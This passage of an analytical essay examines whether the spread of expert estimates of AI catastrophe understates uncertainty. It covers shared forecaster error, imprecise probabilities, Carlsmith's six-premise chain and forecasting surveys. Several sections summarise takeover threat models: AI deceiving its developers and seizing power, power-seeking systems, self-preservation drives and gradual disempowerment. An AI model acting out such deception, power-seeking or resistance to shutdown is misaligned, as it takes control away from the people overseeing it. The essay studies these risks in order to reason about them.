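At r = 0.5, the band for the average is very slightly wider than the spread of the individual estimates. A reader who uses the forecasters' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty would then be about right, but would be too cautious if r is lower and too confident if r is higher. Whether the range of AI catastrophe estimates is too narrow depends largely on r, which the estimates don't include.

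### Finding r

Because c cancels out of every comparison between forecasters, no statistical method can recover r from their answers to a single question. One way to find r is to compare forecasts with known outcomes on many similar questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much error repeated answers from the same language model share. They asked 15 models to estimate quantities that people can only work out roughly, using 529 questions with known answers, and measured each error in factors of ten. On any one question, a model's answers scattered around their average like independent draws, so the scatter alone showed no sign of dependence. But the averages were often far from the truth. Across all the questions, the error that a model repeated each time made up about 91 percent of the error variance for the median model. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent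 ones, and averaging them reduced the typical error by only 1.7 percent.

The researchers also had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread within a team had fallen by 93 percent, but the shared part of the error had hardly changed. Anyone who used the spread to measure uncertainty would have concluded that the teams had become far more accurate. People are much less alike than copies of one program, so the 91 percent is no guide to r among human forecasters.

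Human experts have produced lower figures. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts gave ranges for 586 quantities whose true values were known or later became known. The average correlation between experts in where the true value fell within their ranges was 0.39. With 0.39 as a rough value of r, a panel of 17, about the average size, is equivalent to 2.3 independent experts. Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. In panels that were accurate overall, experts whose 90 percent ranges tended to hit and miss along with everyone else's did better than their colleagues, but in inaccurate panels they did worse.

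Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list higher correlations from earlier studies: 0.60 among staff at *Time* magazine forecasting its annual page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These correlations can overstate r, which in the formula must be the correlation between experts' errors. Cooke notes that experts' forecasts rise and fall together simply because they concern the same quantities, some large and some small.

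Shared error cannot be measured against outcomes that have not happened yet. Knutti and colleagues could measure how climate models' errors correlated for the present climate, but they wrote that it was unclear how this dependence carries over to the future and impossible to determine without future observations. Forecasters of AI catastrophe face the same problem, and they also have no equivalent of the present climate to start from. The nearest substitute is their record on other questions about AI, but the correlation r may be different for those questions than for catastrophe.

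The other way to learn about r is to find out how people arrived at their estimates. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes several pieces of evidence, gives each a weight and adds some random error. Experts' opinions can be correlated even if they rely on different evidence. Suppose one doctor looks only at a blood test and another only at a scan. If the results of the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, so will the doctors' opinions, even if they have never met. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between the pieces of evidence is central to how closely experts agree. Comparing the sources that forecasters cite could therefore miss much of the dependence between their estimates.

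In the model, carelessness adds random error, which makes people look more independent. Suppose the 24 forecasters, with a shared-error variance of 4, answer in a hurry and their private variance rises from 4 to 12. Then r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the visible standard deviation grows from 2 to about 3.5, and the effective number nearly doubles to 3.6. Yet the average becomes slightly less accurate, because the shared error is unchanged and the private errors are larger. The effective number can rise when everyone gets worse because it compares the group with independent people who are just as inaccurate as its members. Some of the variety in quick survey answers about extinction could come from this kind of random error.

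### What economists add to disagreement

Economists have long had to decide whether disagreement among forecasters is a good measure of uncertainty. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, divided forecast errors into a part common to all forecasters and a part specific to each. They showed that:

forecast uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shocks common to all forecasters

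Suppose forecasts of next year's inflation differ by half a percentage point, and then a war doubles the price of oil. All the forecasts will be too low, by an amount that no one could have estimated from the half-point spread. Lahiri and Sheng concluded that disagreement is a better stand-in for uncertainty when the economy is stable and the forecast covers a short period, because shared shocks have less chance to build up. Their data from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters supported this.

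Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 look decades ahead in a field that changes within months, so by the same reasoning disagreement should be an especially poor guide to how uncertain they are. Shared error can come from an event that no forecaster could have known about, such as an oil shock, but people who estimate AI risk might also share a mistaken belief that somebody could already correct. Both kinds of error belong in c, but better reasoning by the forecasters would reduce only the second.

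*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) uses the same American survey and finds that averaging the forecasts of more professionals improves accuracy, with sharply diminishing gains. The average size of the forecasters' errors and the average dependence between those errors account for the pattern. The simple model assumes that all pairs of forecasters are equally correlated. Real pairs differ, but if the forecasters are equally accurate, the formula still holds for their average, with r as the average correlation over all pairs.

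A survey can sometimes reveal a shared assumption by asking people to suppose it is false. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including economists, AI company staff and the general public, to forecast US economic growth. The median forecast was 2.5 percent a year in every group. But when the researchers told participants to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, experts' forecasts rose to around 4 percent and the range of plausible outcomes widened. The groups' agreement on 2.5 percent therefore depended partly on how likely they thought rapid progress was. If it happened, most of their forecasts would probably be too low.

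### Each person's own uncertainty

A forecaster's central estimate also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Two people may both expect AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours in 2030, even though one would be very surprised by 25 percent and the other would hardly be surprised by 50 percent.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* measured this by asking many of its questions three times over. Besides a median, each expert gave a value with a one-in-four chance of proving too high and another with a one-in-four chance of proving too low. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, combined all the curves into one and split its variance into two parts:

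total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance between their central forecasts

In experts' forecasts of the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030, the total standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53 percent of the variance. Disagreement between experts alone would give a standard deviation of about 15 points. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, personal uncertainty made up 49 percent of the variation and disagreement 51 percent. Among the general public, personal uncertainty made up only 37 percent.

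If each of the 24 forecasters in the log-odds example were as unsure of their own answer as the group was divided, the combined standard deviation would be 2.8. One standard deviation either side of 10 percent would then run from about 0.7 to 65 percent. This is an illustration, because the panel's split comes from questions about quantities, such as work hours or sales. Catastrophe questions usually ask for a single percentage, which includes the person's doubt about whether the event will happen but not how unsure they are of the percentage itself. Someone who says 5 percent may think anything from 1 to 20 percent is defensible.

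Adding the experts' uncertainty to their disagreement can make the total range too wide. If each expert's range already allowed fully for shared and private error, adding the disagreement would count the private errors twice. The panel's researchers acknowledge that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way can produce a badly calibrated result. The total can also be too narrow, because people can allow only for mistakes they can imagine. An economist who knows that oil prices jump can widen her range to account for that, but someone who has never questioned an assumption will not have allowed for the chance that it is wrong. The even split between uncertainty and disagreement is therefore not evidence that r is 0.5.

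### When camps widen the spread

So far everyone has shared the same c. If forecasters instead belong to camps with different shared errors, dependence can make the spread wider.

Suppose the correct estimate is 10 percent and the 24 forecasters form two camps of 12. Everyone in the first camp learned from the same sceptics and shares an error of −2 in log-odds. Everyone in the second learned from the same pessimists and shares an error of +2. The private errors within each camp have a standard deviation of 1. The first camp's estimates then centre on 1.5 percent and the second's on 45 percent. The overall standard deviation is about 2.2, more than double what it would be without the shared errors. Both camps are badly wrong, and the estimates within each are fairly close together, but the average of all 24 in log-odds is close to 10 percent because the shared errors cancel.

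This result depends on the camps being equally large and equally wrong. If a survey recruited 18 sceptics and six pessimists, the average would be about 4 percent. With the numbers reversed, it would be about 23 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) considers experts who fall into independent clusters and shows that the best method is to average within each cluster and then take a weighted average of the results, so that a cluster doesn't gain influence simply by having many members.

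The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament may resemble two such camps. Their median estimates of extinction by 2100, 0.38 and 3 percent, are 2.1 units apart in log-odds. That gap is equally compatible with one group being right, both being too low, or both being too high. If the sceptics and pessimists in the example also shared a mistaken assumption that lowered everyone's log-odds by 1, their centres would fall to about 0.5 and 23 percent. They would still be 4 units apart, but their average in log-odds would correspond to 4 percent instead of 10.

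## What can "too narrow" mean when estimates already run from 1 to 99 percent?

The range of a set of climate models is too narrow if the measured temperature falls outside it. The range of AI catastrophe estimates can't seem to be too narrow in this way. Kauk reports that AI researchers' answers to one survey question ran from 0 to 100 percent, which covers every possible probability, so surveying more people could not widen the range.

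The comparison with climate models may also fail for the more basic reason that a catastrophe happens once or not at all, so nobody can measure its probability the way instruments measure temperature. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record and no reliable theory to replace it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would reflect today's technology and not the future systems that people worry about. If the probability has no true value, it is hard to say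 what a range that is too narrow would leave out.

People often have to act on such numbers anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials, and that contested probabilities based on expert judgement are normal in risk management. This is a reason to take the estimates seriously, but it doesn't explain how their range could be too narrow.

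"Too narrow" can mean at least three things. The range might leave out probabilities that the evidence supports. It might include them but with the wrong weights. Or the forecasters might all have overlooked something that could happen.

### Do the estimates leave out any numbers?

The full set of answers spans the whole probability scale, so the objection is correct on this point. But people often shorten the range to "1 to 99 percent," which covers less than it seems to. On the log-odds scale, one in a million is about as far from 1 percent as 1 percent is from 99 percent. About three-quarters of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 1 percent or less for extinction by 2100, so a range starting at 1 percent excludes most of their estimates.

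It would be very hard to show whether 1 percent or one in a million is better supported. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she raises anything below 1 percent to 1 percent. The usual test of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95 percent chance of scoring better on this test.

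That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which gives luck a bigger role. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone has answered. Forecasters who all overstate very small risks could therefore share an error that their track records would never reveal. They may even have an incentive to overstate these risks, because another common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0 percent for something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of what seems plausible. The many tiny estimates in the tournament suggest that plenty of superforecasters didn't do this.

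### When does a wider range change the answer?

A set of estimates can include every number and still give some of them too much weight. But correcting the weights may not change the overall probability of a yes-or-no event. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent, depending on which of two theories about AI is right. Their overall probability of catastrophe should be 10 percent, the average of the two. If the theories instead implied 0.1 and 19.9 percent, the range would be wider, but the average would still be 10 percent. Someone with either view should accept the same bets on whether the catastrophe happens as someone who is sure the risk is exactly 10 percent.

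The same holds for any mixture of probabilities. The overall probability is the weighted average of the possible values. In the standard Bayesian view, a rational person has a single probability for each event and chooses the action with the best average result. The spread around the average probability is then irrelevant to a decision that depends only on whether the catastrophe happens and can't wait for more evidence. A wider range matters only if it moves the average, makes further research more valuable, or affects a decision rule that uses more than the average.

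Widening a range in log-odds usually moves the average. Someone who gives equal weight to 1.5 and 45 percent has an average of 23 percent, and their range is centred on 10 percent in log-odds. Doubling each estimate's distance from that centre gives 0.2 and 86 percent. This raises the average to 43 percent, because the low estimate can fall by at most 1.5 points while the high one can rise much further. If the range is centred above 50 percent, widening it lowers the average. Anyone who widens their range to account for shared error therefore has to choose whether to keep the average or the log-odds centre fixed, and evidence of dependence alone doesn't settle that choice.

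In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. The average can indeed differ greatly from the typical estimate. If nine equally plausible models imply a risk of 0.1 percent and a tenth implies 50 percent, the typical estimate is 0.1 percent but the average is about 5 percent. Someone betting on whether the catastrophe will happen should still use the average, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the dangerous model is right.

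Nearly all of that 5 percent comes from one model, however. If the dangerous model should have a weight of one in 20 instead of one in ten, the average falls to about 2.6 percent. A shared error in how forecasters weight one theory could therefore matter more than their disagreements about everything else.

A wider range can also make research more valuable. Suppose a government can pay 5 billion dollars for a precaution that would certainly prevent a disaster costing 100 billion. If the risk is 10 percent, the expected loss is 10 billion, so the government should pay. Now suppose the risk is equally likely to be 9 or 11 percent. A study to find out which would be worthless, because the precaution makes sense either way. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the study has an even chance of showing that the expected loss is only 1 billion.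 The government would then skip the precaution and be 4 billion better off, so the study is worth up to 2 billion dollars on average. A government that mistook the wide range for the narrow one might not pay for the study.

### Does weak evidence call for a range instead of a number?

Some philosophers and statisticians think a single probability is the wrong way to represent a belief when the evidence is weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains, they use a set of probabilities instead, which works like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. On this view, someone might put the probability of AI catastrophe at "1 to 40 percent" without having any average in mind.

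Defenders of imprecise probabilities often illustrate the idea with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses. The other comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, and nobody has tossed it. A Bayesian may give 50 percent for heads in both cases, although there is far more evidence about the first coin. A defender of imprecise probabilities can give 50 percent for the first and 0 to 100 percent for the second. Bayesians reply that they can represent the difference too, because another toss should barely change their probability for the first coin but could change it a lot for the second.

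The two sides can also disagree about what to do. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. In experiments, many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". For someone who cares only about winning, the first choice makes sense if red is more likely than blue, and the second if blue is more likely than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Both choices make sense if people dislike betting on unknown proportions, although some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than previously thought.

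Precise judgements can also produce a range. Suppose a catastrophe requires that companies build superhuman AI and that governments fail to regulate it, and a forecaster considers the first 60 percent likely and the second 30 percent likely. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 18 percent. If the forecaster has no idea how they are related, it could be anything from 0 to 30 percent. Settling on 18 percent would assume that the events are unrelated, which the forecaster doesn't know.

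*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) makes a well-known argument for the Bayesian side. A person is offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. In one version, bet A loses 10 dollars if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, while bet B wins 15 dollars on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. But a person whose probability for heads runs from 0 to 100 percent may see no clear reason to take either bet, and could refuse both. Elga concluded that no good decision rule for imprecise beliefs would prevent this.

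Other philosophers found decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in a published correction. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga's example therefore doesn't show that imprecise beliefs are irrational, only that people need more than a range to decide how to act.

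It is also unclear where a range should end. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, asks what evidence could justify a range of 20 to 80 percent over one of 20 to 80.001 percent. Choosing the ends of a range seems as arbitrary as choosing a single number, and someone who replaces "10 percent" with "1 to 40 percent" for AI catastrophe has to justify two numbers instead of one. Carr thinks unclear evidence should make people uncertain about which probability to have, but that they can still have a precise one.

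Widening the range to 0 to 100 percent would avoid having to choose its ends, but then evidence that shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction couldn't change the range. Suppose new evidence multiplies every committee member's odds of catastrophe by ten. A member who started at 1 percent moves to about 9 percent, but another who started at 0.1 percent moves to about 1 percent and replaces the first. Some member always started lower, so the committee's range stays at 0 to 100 percent after any amount of such evidence. The encyclopedia calls this problem belief inertia. The full range of survey answers would therefore be a poor choice for anyone's own belief about AI catastrophe.

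A narrower range can still affect decisions. Some people facing unclear risks choose the action with the best worst case. If the government in the earlier example followed this rule and thought the risk was between 1 and 4 percent, its expected loss would be at most 4 billion dollars, so it would reject the 5-billion-dollar precaution. If the range went up to 6 percent, it would take the precaution. A shared assumption that hid the top of the range could therefore change the decision even if it didn't change the average. But somebody has to judge which probabilities belong in the range. If the government used every answer in the survey, the worst case would be certain catastrophe, and it would take almost any precaution that cost less than the disaster.

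### What if everyone overlooked the same possibility?

A range of estimates can include every number even though none of the forecasters has thought of what will happen. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model left out a reaction involving the lithium-7 in the bomb. The designers worked in a mature science and knew that the stakes were high. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat from the Earth to estimate the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's calculation could not include heat from radioactive decay because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

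The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence available at the time supported those alternatives reasonably well. He infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived alternatives too. Ruhmkorff objects that the historical record shows at most that people are bad at noticing good alternatives when they exist, not that any probably exist now. For AI, this means that forecasters' blind spots alone are not evidence of an additional danger. But because of those blind spots, forecasters' failure to think of one is only weak evidence that none exists.

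The possibilities a group has missed are hard to survey. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) discuss this problem for climate models in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*. Researchers have no list of every form a climate model could take, and the paper cites the philosopher Wendy Parker, who calls identifying all the plausible forms "a truly mind-boggling task". Researchers face the same difficulty with AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the numbers that go into them.

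Gradual disempowerment is one path that many scenarios left out. In a typical takeover scenario, an AI system deceives its developers and suddenly seizes power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system tried to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of economic output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human decision-makers will lose out to those that don't. Workers will earn less, so businesses will have less reason to produce what workers want. A state that gets its money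 from taxing AI profits will have less need to keep its citizens content. As companies grow richer, they can spend more on influencing politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. The economy might grow throughout, so the usual statistics could fail to show what was happening.

A forecaster who had only takeovers in mind might multiply the chance that an AI tries to seize power by the chance that it succeeds. The result would leave out gradual disempowerment, however uncertain the forecaster was about both numbers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the danger comes from how whole societies use these systems.

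The question asked partly determines whether an existing estimate includes this path. The survey of AI researchers mentioned disempowerment, so respondents could count a gradual loss of control if they thought of it. Participants answering the forecasting tournament's extinction question could count such a loss only if it killed nearly everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as a separate branch of the probability tree.

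Researchers now list this path more often. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control as a separate risk, and one of the four causes in Kauk's questionnaire is competition that forces people to hand over control to AI. Some earlier forecasters probably had something similar in mind, such as Paul Christiano, who thought irreversible damage to humanity's future was much more likely than extinction. Gradual disempowerment is therefore an example of what a shared picture of catastrophe can leave out, but it doesn't show how much the omission changed the estimates.

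Forecasters can also overlook things that would make a catastrophe less likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. He thinks they leave out meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Workers might organise or voters might demand limits on AI, and including such responses could lower the estimated risk. But Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, and thinks the greatest disruption might come from people's reaction to the prospect of advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would succeed, because the economic pressures that push people out of work would also weaken their political influence. A forecaster who has ignored social responses therefore can't assume that including them would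 raise or lower the estimate.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Forecasters can allow for an oversight without knowing what it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with scientific reports that give extremely low probabilities of disaster. Such a report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound, meaning that it contains no critical flaw. A reader also has to consider what happens if the argument is unsound:

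total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may even be too low. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

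The formula also applies to AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent confident in the framework that most people in the field share, and thinks the risk is 10 percent if that framework is right. If it is wrong, the forecaster thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent. The first case contributes 0.8 × 10, or 8 percentage points, to the total risk. The second adds between 0.2 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 50, or 0.02 to 10 points. The total risk is therefore between about 8 and 18 percent.

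Doubt about the framework raises the total estimate if the risk given a wrong framework is above 10 percent, and lowers it if that risk is below 10 percent. Ord and colleagues could say that doubt raises the estimate because they were discussing extremely low estimates, where almost any alternative is higher. They point out that doubt also lowers extremely high estimates, since almost any alternative is lower. The table uses the same range of 0.1 to 50 percent for the risk if the framework is wrong.

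| Risk if the framework is right | Total risk, 80% confidence in the framework | Total risk, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.3% to 10.3% | 0.4% to 2.9% |
| 10% | 8% to 18% | 9.5% to 12% |
| 99% | 79% to 89% | 94% to 97% |

Doubt about the framework changes extreme estimates the most. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent could rise more than 25-fold, while an estimate of 10 percent would at most double or halve. But forecasters may already have allowed for a mistake when choosing their number, and applying the formula would then count the same doubt twice. The formula's inputs are also guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues admit that the risk if the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate, but they think rough figures can still be useful.

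A range of estimates from 0 to 100 percent doesn't remove this kind of doubt. If nearly everyone relies on the same framework, they may all have failed to allow for it being wrong, even though their answers differ for other reasons. If one person in the survey answered 18 percent, that doesn't show that another, who answered 10 percent, made that allowance.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose two arguments both put the risk at 10 percent, and each has a 20 percent chance of being unsound. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 4 percent. If the risk is 10 percent whenever at least one of them is sound, the total is between 9.6 and 11.6 percent. But if both rely on the same doubtful assumption and fail together, the total is still between 8 and 18 percent, as it is with one argument alone.

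## Do forecasters of AI catastrophe rely on the same arguments and evidence?

Many forecasters publish a number with few or no reasons, so readers often can't tell whether two estimates rest on the same doubtful assumption. Field (2025) approached this problem in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 AI experts about their separate beliefs.

### Tool or agent?

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten took part. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field used a language model to pick out the main objections from 42 earlier interviews, in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, and adapted the top nine.

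The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People who held the other view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

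Beliefs within a cluster may go together because people have read the same things, but they may also follow from one another. Someone who thinks an AI will have no goals has a good reason to think it won't resist being turned off. The two clusters share few premises because they disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be. A mistake about AI goals could therefore mislead one cluster without affecting the other.

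Many of the experts had not learned their views from the technical literature on AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, because these help with almost any goal. It is central to many arguments for catastrophe, but 63 percent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58 percent. Even so, 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs, so some evidently held the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

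Experts who knew these concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and none clearly changed people's views.

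The sample is too small for fine comparisons. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Experts interested in the subject may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is better evidence that two clusters exist than of how many experts belong to each.

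### Six premises, many answers

A single argument can produce very different estimates. In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, broke the path to catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters estimate the same premises. The table shows both sets of estimates.

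| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems with advanced skills that plan and understand their situation is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
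| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Their answers to these three multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent. Their answers to the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his 25 percent. They broadly accepted that companies would build dangerous systems but doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith thinks both sides are largely aware of the same considerations, so much of the disagreement is over how much weight to give each one.

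Carlsmith and the superforecasters reach different estimates partly because they disagree about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. The answer depends partly on what a person values rather than on what will happen, and Carlsmith regards the question as largely philosophical. If the superforecasters had given this premise a probability of 95 percent, as he did, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5 percent.

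The six-premise format may also have affected everyone who used it. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the product of their separate answers. Medians from different people need not multiply to the overall figure, but a known worry about long chains of premises is that forecasters may fail to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. Someone who does this at several steps will get a total that is much too low. Anyone who multiplies the same six premises can make this mistake, whether they start out worried or sceptical.

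Ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities using the same chain, without substantially changing its structure. One of them was David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave 0.00002 percent. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, discussed the report section by section. Eleven members then estimated the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, would take over by 2100. Their estimates ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, and the group's combined figure was 25 percent.

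These people clearly still disagreed after reading the same argument. But its premises leave out gradual disempowerment, which does not require any AI to seek power. If that path adds two percentage points to the risk, every estimate based only on those premises is two points too low. Adding the two points would triple a 1 percent estimate but barely change a 90 percent one.

### Changing the arithmetic

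Bates, whose estimate of 1.6 percent came up earlier, began by searching two online forums for analyses that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each a probability. The search found eleven, which were Carlsmith's report and its ten reviews. It excluded influential books and essays that gave no numbers, and researchers have since built other probability trees. Still, in 2022 nearly everyone who had published such a calculation on those forums used the same structure.

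Bates kept most of that structure but dropped Carlsmith's first premise, assuming that advanced AI would arrive, and added the premise that nobody had deliberately told the AI to wipe out humanity. Forty-two readers of blogs and forums where people discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying their typical answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer for the first step, another person's for the second and so on, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. A single low answer can lower the product much more than a single high answer can raise it. For example, six answers of 60 percent multiply to 4.7 percent. Replacing one of them with 10 percent lowers the product to 0.8 percent, but replacing one with 100 percent raises it only to 7.8 percent. About half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, and about one in 20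 was 50 percent or more.

Picking each answer separately assumes that a person's views on one step are unrelated to their views on the next. A commenter on Bates's essay described an optimist who answers 10 percent at every step and a pessimist who answers 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Picking each step's answer at random from the two lowers the average to 2.6 percent, because most of the combinations include several of the optimist's low answers.

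Bates found only modest correlations in the real data, but replied to another commenter with the figures for people's own answers kept together:

| How the results are averaged | Each person's own answers | Answers mixed between people |
|---|---|---|
| In log-odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary average | 17.3% | 9.6% |

Mixing the answers lowers the result by less than half, while the choice of average changes it at least sixfold. The ordinary average, which is the right one for a bet, gives 9.6 or 17.3 percent, so the very low headline figure comes mostly from averaging the same opinions differently.

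Bates acknowledges that the striking results depend on structural assumptions. The model assumes that one AI must get through every step in a single series to cause a disaster. If containing one dangerous AI doesn't contain the next, humanity may have to succeed many times, and the risk could be much higher. Merging some overlapping steps also produced fewer very low risk estimates. Bates's 1.6 percent estimate and Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate rely on the same series of steps, so both would be less reliable if that structure were wrong.

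### One organisation's measurements

Forecasters share data as well as arguments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. If a system has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour, it succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks that take a person an hour. In early 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

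A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support the date, the group estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of the group's methods extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough. The group preferred another method, which started from a different METR test but also included a task-length calculation.

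titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, shows how much depended on the shape of the curve. The forecasters started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. At a steady pace, ten doublings would take 45 months. But they gave about a 40 percent chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, the time horizon doubles infinitely many times within the same 45 months. It would reach any threshold before the end of 2029, even if today's systems could handle only tasks lasting a nanosecond.

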